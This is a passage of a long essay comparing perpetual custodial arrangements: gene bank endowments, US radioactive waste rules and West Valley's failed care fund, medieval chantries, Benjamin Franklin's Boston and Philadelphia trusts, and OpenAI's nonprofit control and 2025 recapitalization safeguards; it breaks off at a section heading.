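The Crop Trust is building an endowment to support important seed collections forever. Unlike a cemetery's care fund, it comes with outside checks. The Crop Trust coordinated a program for the gene banks of CGIAR, an international network of research centers that includes ICARDA. Outside experts reviewed how each bank worked, and the program expected each bank to have 90% of its collection ready to send out and 90% duplicated elsewhere for safety. ICARDA had duplicated 83% of its collection in Svalbard, which would have fallen short of the duplication target even though it was one of the best backups any large collection has had at the time of a disaster.

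But the endowment covers only a small part of the world's seeds. Crop Trust's *New FAO Report Checks Up on the Health of Crop Diversity Conservation* (2025) says the endowment permanently supports "critical international genebanks". International gene banks hold about 15% of all accessions. National banks hold most of the rest, and they generally depend on government budgets, which can shrink in any year. Between 2010 and 2019, funding fell in 25 of the 71 reporting countries, and in 11 of them it fell by half or more. Over the same period, the number of accessions held in those 25 countries grew by 16%.

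The Crop Trust and the secretariat of the crop diversity treaty run a separate emergency reserve for gene banks threatened by disasters or war. The Crop Trust argues that the almost 400 emergencies described in FAO's assessment show the need for it, but FAO was counting efforts to give farmers seed after droughts, floods and other disasters, not rescues of gene banks. The gene banks in Kharkiv and Aleppo are better evidence of that need.

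The reserve received a gift of €50,000 in October 2026. Crop Trust's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Partners Direct Princess of Asturias Prize Money* (2026) announced that the vault's three partners were giving away the money from a Spanish award, and FAO's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault partners donate EUR 50 000 Princess of Asturias* names the reserve as the recipient. The gift would come to less than €2 for each of the 30,000 samples that ICARDA regrew in a typical year.

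Even rich countries can neglect this work. The US Department of Agriculture runs one of the world's largest gene bank systems. Gustin and Aldhous (2026) found in *Under Trump, the Department of Agriculture Has Ditched Conservation and Climate Efforts* that the department lost 21% of its workforce in 2025, though that figure does not show how many people left the gene banks. In 2026 the department decided to close its research center at Beltsville, Maryland. It said that modernizing 11 of the center's more than 400 buildings and catching up on repairs would cost $500 million, plus $40 million a year.

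The closure does not directly threaten any seeds, because the collections are elsewhere. The department plans a new distribution center for them in Iowa. Guarino (2026), in *The NPGS after Beltsville*, is more worried about a team at Beltsville that helps the separate gene banks acquire, exchange and document their samples. The department has not made clear whether it will move the team intact or split it up. Guarino warns that dispersing the team could weaken institutional knowledge of the system's procedures, which would not show up in any count of accessions.

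Money is still available for newer work. *USDA bolsters crop sequencing research with $180m initiative* (Daily, 2026) reports that the department is putting $180 million into crop genomics while tightening its budget for 2027. Sequencing can make a collection more useful by showing which samples carry which genes and which are unnecessary duplicates. But plants cannot be grown from sequence data alone, so someone still has to keep the seeds alive.

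American gene banks keep many of their backups at a federal laboratory in Fort Collins, Colorado. Those copies would survive a fire at the original gene bank, but they depend on the same department and budget as the originals. Some collections have even less protection. At the end of 2022, a single federal repository held 3,615 of the world's 3,733 pecan accessions, with no safety duplicates on record.

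## Radioactive waste sites and the 100-year limit on relying on institutions

The custodian of a radioactive waste site has to keep people away from the waste until it decays. For some waste, that takes far longer than any organization has lasted.

A radioactive substance loses half its radioactivity in each half-life. Cesium-137, a common product of nuclear reactors, has a half-life of about 30 years, and plutonium-239 has one of about 24,000 years.

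| Time after burial | Cesium-137 remaining | Plutonium-239 remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 10% | 99.7% |
| 500 years | 0.001% | 98.6% |
| 10,000 years | Practically none | 75% |

A custodian with a 0.1% annual risk of failure has a 90% chance of lasting a century but only about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. A 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years would require an annual risk of about one in 95,000. No organization has a record that could show that its risk is that low. American regulators therefore limit how long the designers of a waste site may assume that anyone will be looking after it.

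### What the rules allow

Two federal agencies have set such limits. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set one for the most dangerous material: spent reactor fuel, the high-level waste left after reprocessing it, and waste containing plutonium or other elements heavier than uranium. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set the other for low-level waste, such as contaminated equipment and clothing.

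Both limits concern institutional controls, which work only while some organization maintains them. The EPA classifies guarding, maintaining, monitoring and cleaning up a site as "active" controls, and markers and archives as "passive" ones.

Before burying waste covered by EPA's rule, a developer must calculate how much radioactivity could escape over 10,000 years. *Assurance requirements*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, bars these calculations from counting "any contributions from active institutional controls", such as guards, more than 100 years after disposal. The same section says that the controls should continue for as long as practicable. Guards may therefore stay longer than 100 years, but the developer has to show that the site would be safe without them after that point.

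The NRC's rule is similar. According to FindLaw's *Institutional requirements*, "institutional controls may not be relied upon for more than 100 years" after control of the site passes to its owner, which must be a state or the federal government. The 100 years therefore start only after the operator has finished burying waste and handed over the site. During that time the owner must monitor the site, do minor upkeep and manage the money set aside for the work.

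The NRC also sorts waste by how long it would endanger someone who digs it up by accident. According to the text on FindLaw, the two lower classes, A and B, need no special protection against digging because the owner will control access for up to 100 years. Class C waste is still too dangerous after that, so operators must bury it deeper or under a barrier designed to last 500 years. The decay table shows why these time limits work for cesium but not for plutonium.

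EPA's 100-year limit applies to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, the Energy Department's repository in a New Mexico salt formation. A separate rule for that site, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Active institutional controls*, repeats the limit and requires the department to describe which controls it plans and for how long. EPA's limit does not apply directly to sites the NRC licenses, because the NRC objected that EPA had no authority to impose it there. The two agencies agreed that the NRC would write equivalent requirements into its own rules.

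EPA's wording was unchanged in FindLaw's June 2026 copy. That month the NRC proposed a major revision of its low-level waste rules. According to the announcement (NRC, 2026), the revision would open a disposal route for waste more radioactive than Class C, which has been stranded at sites around the country. Some of it could be buried near the surface. The NRC's *Meeting Summary of the July 14, 2026, Public Meeting on Executive Order* (2026) describes changes to which waste a site may accept and what analysis it must do, and lists no change to the 100-year limit. But if operators bury longer-lived waste near the surface, a century of guarding will cover a smaller part of the time it is dangerous, and safety will depend more on the analysis being right.

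### Why EPA chose 100 years

EPA gave its reasons for the 100-year limit in the Federal Register (1985). The agency had proposed letting developers rely on active controls for "a few hundred years", but many commenters thought that was too long. EPA reduced the limit to 100 years, which it had proposed in 1978 and most commenters had supported then.

EPA argued that active controls "do not appear to be reliable enough" over the periods for which the waste is dangerous, and that safety should come from the choice of site and the design. That argument supports a limit, but it would support 50 or 200 years about as well, and EPA did not derive the 100-year limit from failure rates. Even 100 years is generous, since a custodian with a 1% annual risk of failure would probably not last that long.

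The EPA trusted markers and records for longer than it trusted guards. It assumed that society as a whole would remember where the waste was, although some people would overlook or misunderstand the warnings. It noted that drilling crews already sometimes enter places they would have known to avoid from existing records. For the New Mexico repository, the rule reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Passive institutional controls* lets the Energy Department claim that markers and records reduce the chance of intrusion for several hundred years at most. The department can never assume that they reduce it to zero.

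Assuming that future people will know nothing about a repository could also lead to a worse choice of site. Salt formations keep waste away from flowing groundwater especially well, but people mine salt and look for other resources near it. Developers who had to make this assumption might choose a rock that attracts fewer miners but isolates the waste less well. EPA also thought that anyone capable of drilling into a deep repository would be part of an organized project and fairly likely to come across the records. That is less true of a shallow site, which someone might disturb during ordinary activities.

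EPA could rely so little on guards because it thought deep burial would work without them. Its models of several repositories predicted between about 10 and a little over 100 premature cancer deaths over 10,000 years from the waste of 100,000 metric tons of reactor fuel. The standard allowed 1,000 deaths, which was within EPA's wide range of estimates for the original uranium ore if left unmined. EPA wrote that it might have chosen considerably different standards if repositories could not provide such good protection. Its rule therefore depends on having a safe alternative to a permanent custodian.

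### West Valley

The only commercial plant to reprocess spent nuclear fuel in the United States operated from 1966 to 1972 at West Valley, New York. The chemical company W.R. Grace set up Nuclear Fuel Services to build and run it on state land. According to Shaw (2018), who testified to Congress for the state's energy authority, the federal Atomic Energy Commission thought a private company was unsuitable to look after the waste long term. In 1963, at the commission's request, the company amended its license application to show that New York would keep ownership of the site and provide perpetual care.

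New York has an interest in stressing the federal government's role, since the two have long disagreed about who should pay. But federal auditors at the GAO also found that the state was ultimately responsible for the waste. Their report, *Issues Related To The Closing Of The Nuclear Fuel Services, Incorporated* (Keller, 1977), is the best early account of the site's condition and finances.

The company closed the plant in 1972 to enlarge it and reduce workers' exposure to radiation. It decided in 1976 not to reopen because new safety requirements had made the work too expensive, according to GAO's *Status of Efforts To Clean Up the Shut-Down Western New York Nuclear* (1980). The work would have cost an estimated $615 million. In its six years of operation, the plant had processed about 640 metric tons of fuel and produced about 600,000 gallons of liquid high-level waste.

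A later GAO report dates the site's return to state control to 1976, but Keller found Nuclear Fuel Services still responsible for it in March 1977. The company's lease and agreements ran until the end of 1980, when responsibility would pass to the state. Because the contract had always provided for this transfer, the company could stop caring for the waste without going bankrupt or breaking its contract.

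In April 1965, before the plant opened, water collected in the excavation for the waste tanks and lifted the concrete vaults, with the steel tanks inside them, by as much as three or four feet. The builder concluded that the tanks were undamaged but submitted no inspection data, and the Atomic Energy Commission did not require anyone to re-examine the welds. By 1977 one tank had about 30,000 gallons of radioactive sludge at the bottom, and nobody fully understood the sludge's properties or had shown how to remove all of it.

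New York had required the company to pay into a perpetual care fund. The auditors compared the fund with rough estimates, in 1976 dollars, of what the site would need.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Money in the fund | About $2.9 million |
| Amount required when the state took over | $4 million |
| Repairs at the low-level burial ground | $34,000 to $431,000 |
| Keeping the liquid waste in tanks forever | $58 million to $357 million |
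| Removing, solidifying and shipping it instead | $116 million to $567 million |
| Decommissioning the plant | $19.7 million to $65.7 million |

The auditors warned that some estimates contained errors and questionable data, and the decommissioning figures came from a larger plant in South Carolina. But even the lowest estimate for the liquid waste was more than fourteen times the amount the fund was supposed to reach.

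The fund's smallest part, for the low-level burial ground, was inadequate too. The state had charged 8 cents per cubic foot of waste at first and 15 cents by the time burials stopped in 1975. With interest, these fees had produced about $190,000 for roughly 2.3 million cubic feet. Water was seeping into three trenches, and the company had to pump it out and treat it. The most expensive proposed solution, a synthetic liner, would cost $431,000 and last perhaps 20 to 25 years. If the fund earned 3% a year above inflation, installing a liner immediately and replacing it every 25 years would require about $825,000, more than four times the fund's balance.

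Like California's cemetery care funds, the West Valley fund relied on payments that were too low from the start. Cemetery owners at least know what it costs to maintain the grounds, but New York couldn't calculate how large its fund needed to be because nobody knew what long-term care of the waste would cost. The state set its charges before anyone had shown how to solidify this kind of waste, and federal regulators had spent six years on decommissioning guidelines for reprocessing plants without finishing them.

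The state said it could not solve the technical problems without substantial federal help, and asked the federal energy agency to take over the whole site. The agency agreed only to hold talks. In 1980 GAO reported that cleanup estimates ranged from $41.6 million to $1.1 billion, and that the most acceptable option would cost $180 million. GAO argued that the federal government should pay part of the cost because it had encouraged the project.

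Congress settled the matter that year by putting the Energy Department in charge of solidifying the waste. The law, as published by CustomsMobile, requires the state to pay 10% of the project's cost and lets it use the perpetual care fund to do so. At the $180 million estimate, the state's share would have been $18 million, more than four times the fund's target size.

By February 2020 the Energy Department had spent about $3.1 billion, according to GAO. That is about 170 times what the $4 million fund would have been worth if it had kept up with inflation from 1976. The department had solidified the high-level waste and, since 2011, demolished 51 of 55 structures, but the solidified waste was still on the site. ExchangeMonitor's *Final Cost of West Valley Cleanup Could Hit $10B, GAO Says* (2021) reports that the remaining work could cost between $1.4 billion and $10.6 billion, depending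 mostly on how much contamination the department digs up and ships elsewhere.

The endowment failed, but the site still had a custodian after the company left because the Atomic Energy Commission had insisted on a public owner. That owner, New York State, could not simply close, and the federal government eventually provided the money. Taxpayers who had never agreed to the project paid for most of the cleanup. West Valley was the first plant of its kind and unusually difficult to clean up, so its costs are a poor guide to those of an ordinary burial ground. They are stronger evidence that early cost estimates for a new and permanent duty can be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

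### Guards or barriers

The West Valley trenches, for example, need an active custodian to stay safe, because they fill with water if the pumping stops. A deep layer of dry rock is part of the site itself and keeps working after everyone has gone. Most sites use both kinds of protection, and the choice between them is partly about when to spend the money.

A study that Keller cites compared three ways of closing the South Carolina plant. "Layaway" meant leaving the plant in place, with some protective equipment running and staff watching it. Protective storage meant removing loose contamination and adding physical barriers, which reduced the need for surveillance. Dismantling meant removing all the radioactive material.

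| Method | Cost at the start | Cost including 100 years of surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Layaway | $4.8 million | $65.7 million |
| Protective storage | $7.4 million | $19.7 million |
| Dismantling | $33.0 million | $33.0 million |

Layaway costs the least at the start but the most over a century. An endowment would change that comparison. Layaway's surveillance averages about $609,000 a year, which an endowment of about $20 million would cover indefinitely at a return of 3% above inflation. The total would then be about $25 million, $8 million less than dismantling the plant.

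This saving is real only if the fund earns its 3%, nobody takes the money and someone competent is always there to spend it. An ordinary cost comparison leaves out those risks, so it favors the method that depends most on the custodian. The 100-year limit partly corrects this bias for new disposal sites, because a developer cannot promise cheap guarding later instead of choosing a better site or building a stronger barrier.

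Built-in safety has its own weaknesses. Dismantling a plant only moves its waste, and the 1.3 million cubic feet of low-level waste that West Valley had shipped out by 2020 is now in someone else's care. Designers can also be wrong about how rock, water and metal will behave over thousands of years, and a barrier can fail without anyone knowing unless someone monitors it. For this reason EPA's rule requires several kinds of barrier, monitoring after the site closes, and a design that lets people recover most of the waste for a reasonable time if something goes wrong. Monitoring and recovery both need a custodian, so the rule still relies on one as a backup even though designers must make the site safe without one.

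### Sites already contaminated

EPA's rule does not apply to waste buried before the rule took effect, because by then it was too late to choose a better site or design. The rule therefore does not cover old waste at many of the sites where the United States made nuclear weapons. In a 2000 study of these sites, the National Research Council found that most would never be clean enough for unrestricted use. It advised the Energy Department to assume in its planning that many of the barriers and institutional controls there would eventually fail.

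The council based this advice on case histories, research on how organizations behave, and the limits of what scientists knew about how contamination moves underground. It had no count of how many controls had failed and how many had held, so its assumption is a precaution, and planners cannot use it to predict whether a particular fence or clay cover will last 20 years or 200. The advice is still useful because a planner who expects failure will remove more contamination while money is available, use barriers that do not all fail for the same reason, and keep looking for problems after the cleanup officially ends.

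In 2003, the Energy Department gave care of finished sites to a separate Office of Legacy Management. The office is responsible for about 100 sites, including former weapons plants and places where companies processed uranium ore. Its staff inspect covers and fences, test groundwater, keep records and enforce limits on land use.

The office's duties at uranium sites come from a law that decides in advance who will take over each site. The NRC's *Custody and Long Term Care of Uranium and Thorium Mill Tailings Disposal* explains that once a company has closed a site, the state may take over its long-term care, and if the state declines, the federal government must. The new custodian must give the NRC a detailed surveillance plan. A uranium company can therefore leave without the kind of dispute over the next custodian that arose at West Valley.

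Even a federal custodian can be unprepared for a barrier to fail. In 2020, GAO auditors found that the Department of Energy's Office of Legacy Management had not planned adequately for sites that might need major new cleanup work, which could be beyond its expertise and resources. The National Research Council had told the department twenty years earlier to expect this situation. The office also depends on money that Congress approves each year, although some of the waste at its sites will be dangerous for thousands of years.

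## Medieval chantries and Benjamin Franklin's two trusts

The perpetual care fund at West Valley never held enough money to do its job. By contrast, much of the money in England's medieval chantries and in the two trusts Benjamin Franklin left to Boston and Philadelphia outlasted its original purpose.

### Masses for the dead

A chantry was an endowment that paid a priest to sing masses for its founder's soul. Medieval Catholics believed that most souls suffered in purgatory before reaching heaven, and that masses shortened their stay. The founder usually gave land, and the rents paid the priest. *The growth and decline of cryonics* (2016) dates the first perpetual mass, a royal foundation, to the 1180s.

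By the 1540s England probably had more than two thousand chantries. The usual figure, 2,374 chantries and free chapels, comes from the antiquary William Camden, who published it decades after they had closed. Other chantries had already disappeared. After the Black Death of 1348–49, rents fell and priests' wages rose, so some endowments could no longer support a priest. In 1391 the bishop of London merged many of the poorer chantries at St Paul's Cathedral. Some founders' heirs took back the land that funded them, especially after Henry VIII began closing monasteries and it seemed likely that chantries would be next.

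The Crown took the rest for financial and religious reasons. An act of 1545 cited the cost of Henry's wars with France and Scotland, but he died before taking many chantries. A second act, passed in 1547 under his son Edward VI, condemned belief in purgatory as superstition and promised to spend the proceeds on schools, universities and the poor. The Crown sold much of the land and spent a good deal of the money on another war with Scotland. The priests received pensions. Where a priest had also taught a school, officials often kept it open on a fixed stipend, which lost value as prices rose.

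Each chantry had its own land and priest, so a dishonest patron in one county did no harm to a chantry in another. But all chantries were subject to Parliament, and their independence did not protect them when Parliament ended nearly all of them with one act.

*The growth and decline of cryonics* compares chantries with the funds that pay for frozen patients today. It notes that "perpetual" masses lasted less than 400 years, about as long as the wait for revival it predicts for most patients. It argues that cryonics organizations are unlikely to last as long, because they are very small businesses, whereas the medieval Church was as powerful as a state.

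The comparison overstates how long individual chantries lasted. The practice survived for nearly four centuries, but a chantry founded in 1500 had 47 years at most. The comparison may also understate cryonics' chances, because the Church's wealth was part of what attracted the Crown, and a government would gain little by seizing a small fund. The important similarity is that in both arrangements people paid in advance for a service they could not check, and its value depended on a belief that many others rejected. In 1547, people who rejected the belief behind chantries controlled the government.

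### Franklin's plan

Franklin had set up as a printer with loans from two friends. In 1789 he added a codicil, or amendment, to his will, leaving £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to help other young men in the same way. *Codicil to his Will* required the cities to lend the money at 5% interest to married craftsmen under 25 who had completed an apprenticeship. Each man could borrow between £15 and £60, needed two respectable citizens to guarantee the debt, and had to repay a tenth of the principal each year. The managers would then lend the repayments to someone else.

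At 5% compound interest, money grows about 131-fold in a century, so Franklin expected each £1,000 to become £131,000. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the other £31,000 for a second century:

£31,000 × 131 = £4,061,000

The city would get £1,061,000 of that and the state £3 million, to spend as they chose. Franklin died in April 1790, and his executors paid Boston $4,444.44 the following March. The figures in the second column are his projections converted at the same rate.

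| | Projection for each city | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $4,444 | $4,444 | $4,444 |
| After about 100 years | $582,000 | $391,000 | About $100,000 |
| After about 200 years | $18 million | $4.6 million | About $2 million |

Boston's fund grew by about 4.6% a year in the first century and Philadelphia's by about 3.2%. Boston missed Franklin's assumed return by less than half a percentage point a year, but that left it a third short of the sum he projected. Inflation also makes the final sums look larger than they were. The historian Whitfield Bell, interviewed in *Franklin invents $6.5 million squabble* (Butterfield, 1990), thought the original £2,000 might have bought as much in 1790 as $1 million did two centuries later. On that estimate, the $6.5 million left in the two trusts was worth six or seven times the original gift, not counting what the cities had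 withdrawn after the first century.

### Bad debts in one city, idle money in the other

Franklin's projection assumed that borrowers would always repay and that the money would never lie idle. Philadelphia had trouble collecting its loans. Appalachian State University's *Philadelphia and Boston During the Early Times* reproduces a committee's April 1837 report to the city council, which found that 112 of the 193 people who had borrowed from the fund still owed it money. Nineteen had never paid anything, though some of their accounts had been open for 34 years, and 58 of the debts were possibly too old to enforce. The fund would hold $23,627 if everyone paid, but the committee called full repayment hopeless. It thought careful management would have produced nearly $39,833.

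Boston's treasurer had reported almost the same total a few months earlier, about $24,300, but $22,739 of it was earning interest at a life insurance company and only about $1,400 was out on loan. Philadelphia had kept lending and lost much of its money. Boston sued borrowers who fell behind and collected from their guarantors, who had to pay some or all of at least 50 of the 91 loans made since 1811. This protected the fund but made guarantors hard to find, and for five years the managers had made no more than about one loan a year.

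A Boston banker credited his city's lead to "keeping the politicians out", according to BenefitsPRO's *The Tale of Two Trusts* (2017), but aldermen helped to manage the Boston fund from 1822 until the early 1900s. It probably mattered more that the insurance company held most of the money from 1827 to 1931, out of reach of both politicians and unreliable borrowers. Schwartz (2009), in *Ben Franklin's Gift that Keeps on Giving*, accuses officials in both cities of diverting "huge sums" to pay public debt in Philadelphia and fund building projects in Boston. He gives no amounts, and the Boston fund's growth rate makes large diversions there unlikely.

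Philadelphia's fund grew faster than Boston's in the second century. Philanthropy Roundtable's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?* reports that in 1907 the city's fund held $172,350 and transferred $133,076 of it to the Franklin Institute, a center for science education. The remaining $39,000 or so grew by about 4.8% a year to $2 million in 1990. The $102,000 that Boston kept after its own payout in 1894 grew by only about 4% a year. These rates also reflect what the managers spent or lent at low interest, so they do not measure investment skill alone. But they do not support Bell's view that Boston ended with more because it invested more wisely, except for the first hundred years.

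### Loans without apprentices

Franklin's terms were meant for apprentices who could expect to open their own workshops, a path that was already disappearing. By the 1830s many young men went straight into factories and had no business to borrow for. Boston's managers relaxed the rules so that an applicant could "be simply a mechanic", according to Appalachian State University's *Additional Info on Problems in Boston and Philadelphia*, but demand for the loans had nearly vanished by mid-century.

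The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *The Franklin Foundation vs. Attorney General & others* (1960) traces the decline in lending. In the first few years, borrowers had nearly all of the money. By 1836 they had less than 6% of it, and by 1866 less than 1%. The managers made their last loan to a craftsman in about 1886. The accounts looked better every year, and the managers had neither stolen anything nor decided to abandon the fund's purpose.

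Franklin put Boston's selectmen, its elected town officers, in charge of the fund alongside three ministers. Boston no longer had selectmen once it became a city in 1822, and the codicil did not provide for successors. The aldermen took over, and the state's highest court did not rule until 1903 that they had no right to. The court then appointed nine new managers under its general power to look after charitable funds. The principle, as Vierling (1923) explains in *The Franklin Trust*, is that courts will not let a trust fail because it has no trustee. Franklin's fund therefore survived a gap in succession that would have been fatal to a frozen patient.

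Boston had planned to spend its first payout on the debt for Franklin Park, but a lawsuit by Franklin's heirs tied up the money, and the city paid the debt from other funds. The managers then proposed a trade school as a modern replacement for apprenticeship. After another decade of disputes and a matching gift from Andrew Carnegie, the school opened in 1908 with 533 students.

### The law on gifts that last for ever

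The heirs had gone to court in 1890, arguing that the trusts were void and the money was theirs. Their case drew on an old suspicion of owners who try to control property long after death. The rule against perpetuities limits such control. In its classic form, it voids a private gift unless the gift is certain to take effect or fail within 21 years of the death of someone alive when it was made. In *Hillyard v. Miller*, an 1849 Pennsylvania decision, Gibson applied the rule just as strictly to trusts that accumulate income, quoting an English judge's warning that perpetual family trusts "would be destructive of the commonwealth". If Franklin had left £1,000 to grow for 200 years and then go to his descendants, the rule would have voided the gift.

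Charities are exempt, because they benefit the public and remain supervised by the courts and the attorney general. A Philadelphia judge whom Schwartz quotes rejected the heirs' claim on this ground: "The fact that a charity is a perpetuity, is no objection to it". Pennsylvania's supreme court avoided the question. In *Franklin's Estate*, Heydrick was willing to assume that the trust was illegal, but held that a city could not become a trustee for private heirs, so the court the heirs had chosen had no jurisdiction. The heirs lost their final appeal in 1893.

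The exemption depends on what the law counts as charity. In a case described by the Superior Court of Pennsylvania (1937), a judge voided a gift under the rule after finding that neither of the organizations involved had served a religious, charitable, literary or scientific purpose. English courts treated gifts for masses as void "superstitious uses" for centuries after the Reformation, until the House of Lords abandoned that position in 1919.

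A charity that can last for ever will probably outlive the conditions it was designed for. Under the doctrine of cy-près, from the Norman French for "as near as possible", a court can redirect a charity's money to a similar purpose when the original one becomes impossible or impractical. The trustees cannot do this themselves, and in Massachusetts neither can the legislature. In 1977 lawmakers there considered a bill to promise Boston's Franklin money to Boston University, and the state's highest court advised that it would be unconstitutional (Greaney 1993, *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General*).

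In 1959 the Franklin Foundation, which managed both the Boston fund and the school, asked the court to end the trust 32 years early and give the school the money, as a new state law proposed. It argued that the loans were Franklin's only purpose and that no modified version of them was workable. The court refused because Franklin had also wanted to make gifts to the city and state after 200 years, which was still possible. The judges added that the foundation had avoided asking for cy-près, where it would have had to compete with other charities.

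The foundation had an interest in saying that lending was impracticable, and the trust's later loans soon cast doubt on that claim. Mental Floss reports that more than 7,000 medical students received loans from the Boston trust between 1960 and 1990. But the foundation had also worried about preserving the fund's value, and that concern was reasonable. The fund grew from $1.58 million in 1959 to $4.65 million in the early 1990s, while consumer prices more than quadrupled, so it lost over a third of its purchasing power.

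### Spending the last of the money

The Boston school was relying on the final payout. In 1993 the court ruled that the money belonged to the city and state, and the school's president told Nealon (1993) that his staff had been waiting 34 years for it. According to a note added later to a copy of her article, the legislature gave the school the money anyway. The Christian Science Monitor's *Benjamin Franklin bankrolled 200 years of small business loans*, a review of Michael Meyer's book on the bequest, also says that the school received all of it. Franklin's instructions had prevailed in court, and the school ended up with less purchasing power than if it had received the money in 1959. The delay had also let thousands of medical students borrow from the fund.

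Philadelphia's share was about $520,000. City officials first planned to spend it on two festivals and proposed inviting Ben Vereen and Aretha Franklin to perform because of their names, as Billy Penn (2023) recounts. After a public outcry, the mayor appointed a panel under Bell, which recommended grants for high school graduates learning a trade. Because the trust had a fixed end date, people at least had to argue in public about what the money was for.

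Pennsylvania's larger share went to the Franklin Institute and to community foundations around the state. The Los Angeles Times article *Ben Franklin's Bequest Helps Students Pay for College* describes how some of the foundations used the money. One gave $1,300 to a fire company, because Franklin had supported firefighting, and another set up scholarships at a technical college. Other grants supported women's health and disabled children.

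Historians and administrators disagree about whether this honored Franklin's wishes. Yenawine (1995), in *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue*, argues that the managers in both cities failed him by not lending continuously. Franklin thought that people working toward financial independence would build a strong community, and Yenawine believes the managers undervalued that idea. On this reading, a large balance doesn't excuse the managers, because the loans were supposed to do good throughout the two centuries.

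Others see sensible adaptation. Vierling wrote in 1923 that the Boston fund "has served the community well", although the original plan could no longer operate. John Alviti, a curator at the Franklin Institute, said Franklin "would have approved" of the technical scholarships. Some newer laws also give founders less protection. Nonprofit Issues' *Court Affirms Trial Court Decision Denying Termination of Charitable Trust* reports that, in a state supreme court's view, one such statute no longer sets a higher standard for ending a trust against its founder's intent. The court still upheld the decision to keep the trust in that case going.

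Franklin's words support both sides, but on different points. He left the final sums to the cities and states without conditions, "not presuming to carry my views farther", so the schools and scholarships of the 1990s did not go against his wishes. He also expected unforeseen difficulties and trusted that people would find ways around them. But he hoped that none of the money would ever lie idle, and in Boston almost all of it went unlent for more than a century. In the 1840s, when few young men could meet the loan terms, the managers could have asked a court to widen them.

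The dissolution of the chantries is harder to defend as adaptation. Their purpose had not become impossible in 1547, since priests could have gone on singing masses if the government had let them. Protestants who thought purgatory was a fiction could reasonably prefer to fund schools. But much of the money went to a war, which was neither what the founders wanted nor what the act promised.

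## OpenAI's nonprofit control and its safety pledges

Franklin's managers had to ask a court before changing what his money was for. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has changed its legal form twice. Its own directors made the decision both times, and public officials negotiated the terms only the second time.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several researchers founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Many of its beneficiaries are therefore not yet born. Delaware law makes the state's attorney general their representative, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

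### The charter and the capped-profit company

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter declaring that its primary duty was to humanity. In a clause unusual for a technology developer, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and left the details for later. The directors needed nobody's approval to adopt the charter, and they gave outsiders no way to enforce it.

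In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board kept control, and investors had to accept that the mission came before their returns. The directors could have refused to set up the subsidiary. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have gone to court, but neither did. Elon Musk had left the board in 2018, so he had no vote.

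### Five days in November 2023

The board still had the power to dismiss the chief executive, and on November 17, 2023, four of its six directors removed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. No shareholder could overrule them. But nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, offered to hire them. Many employees stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

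The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI put profit ahead of safety in this case. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the board removed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of worries about product safety, and that his conduct did not require his removal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes more than once.

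Whichever account is right, the board had full legal control but could not enforce its decision. Much of OpenAI's value lay in its employees, who could leave for Microsoft, whereas a seed collection stays in place when its keepers disagree.

### The conversion of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of the conversion, the nonprofit would have lost control of the company and become a separate philanthropy with no explicit link to AI safety.

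The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have asked a court to block OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI announced in May that the nonprofit would stay in control, and wrote to Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition rested on "serious misconceptions". Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, attributes the change of plan to pressure from her and Bonta.

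The conversion took effect on October 28, 2025. It removed the profit caps, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation held 26% of the new company at closing, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation also received a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

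Both states obtained conditions in return for not objecting. The fullest text of these conditions is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The weaknesses in the table come partly from that text and partly from a September review by Not For Private Gain (2026).

| Condition | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Only the foundation's board can appoint the company's directors | The same board can decide to give up the shares that carry this power |
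| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and never shareholders' profits | OpenAI had not explained publicly which decisions count as safety and security |
| The foundation's safety committee can halt a release, even when a model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds | The committee's members are part-time directors with no known staff of their own |
| The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or of the company's mission | The state receives a warning, but would need a court to stop the change |
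| Within a year, a second director must serve only on the foundation's board | OpenAI had named nobody by early September, about seven weeks before the deadline |

The foundation can also remove the company's directors, although the agreement does not make that power exclusive.

Two terms strengthen the notice requirement. The 21 days begin only when the state has all the material facts, and the foundation has to pay for any experts the attorney general hires. But officials still have to act on the notice, and a banker's warning to Michigan's cemetery commissioner in 2004 did not stop the money from being withdrawn.

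The California agreement continues indefinitely unless both sides agree in writing to end it, so a future attorney general could release OpenAI from it. Attorneys general in both states are elected, and nobody knows how much those in office in 2060 will care about OpenAI.

*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI has dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. This probably matters less than it sounds, because the agreements deal with safety separately and the company cannot change its mission without the foundation's written approval. The more serious problem is that almost the same people would request and grant that approval.

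### One set of directors on two boards

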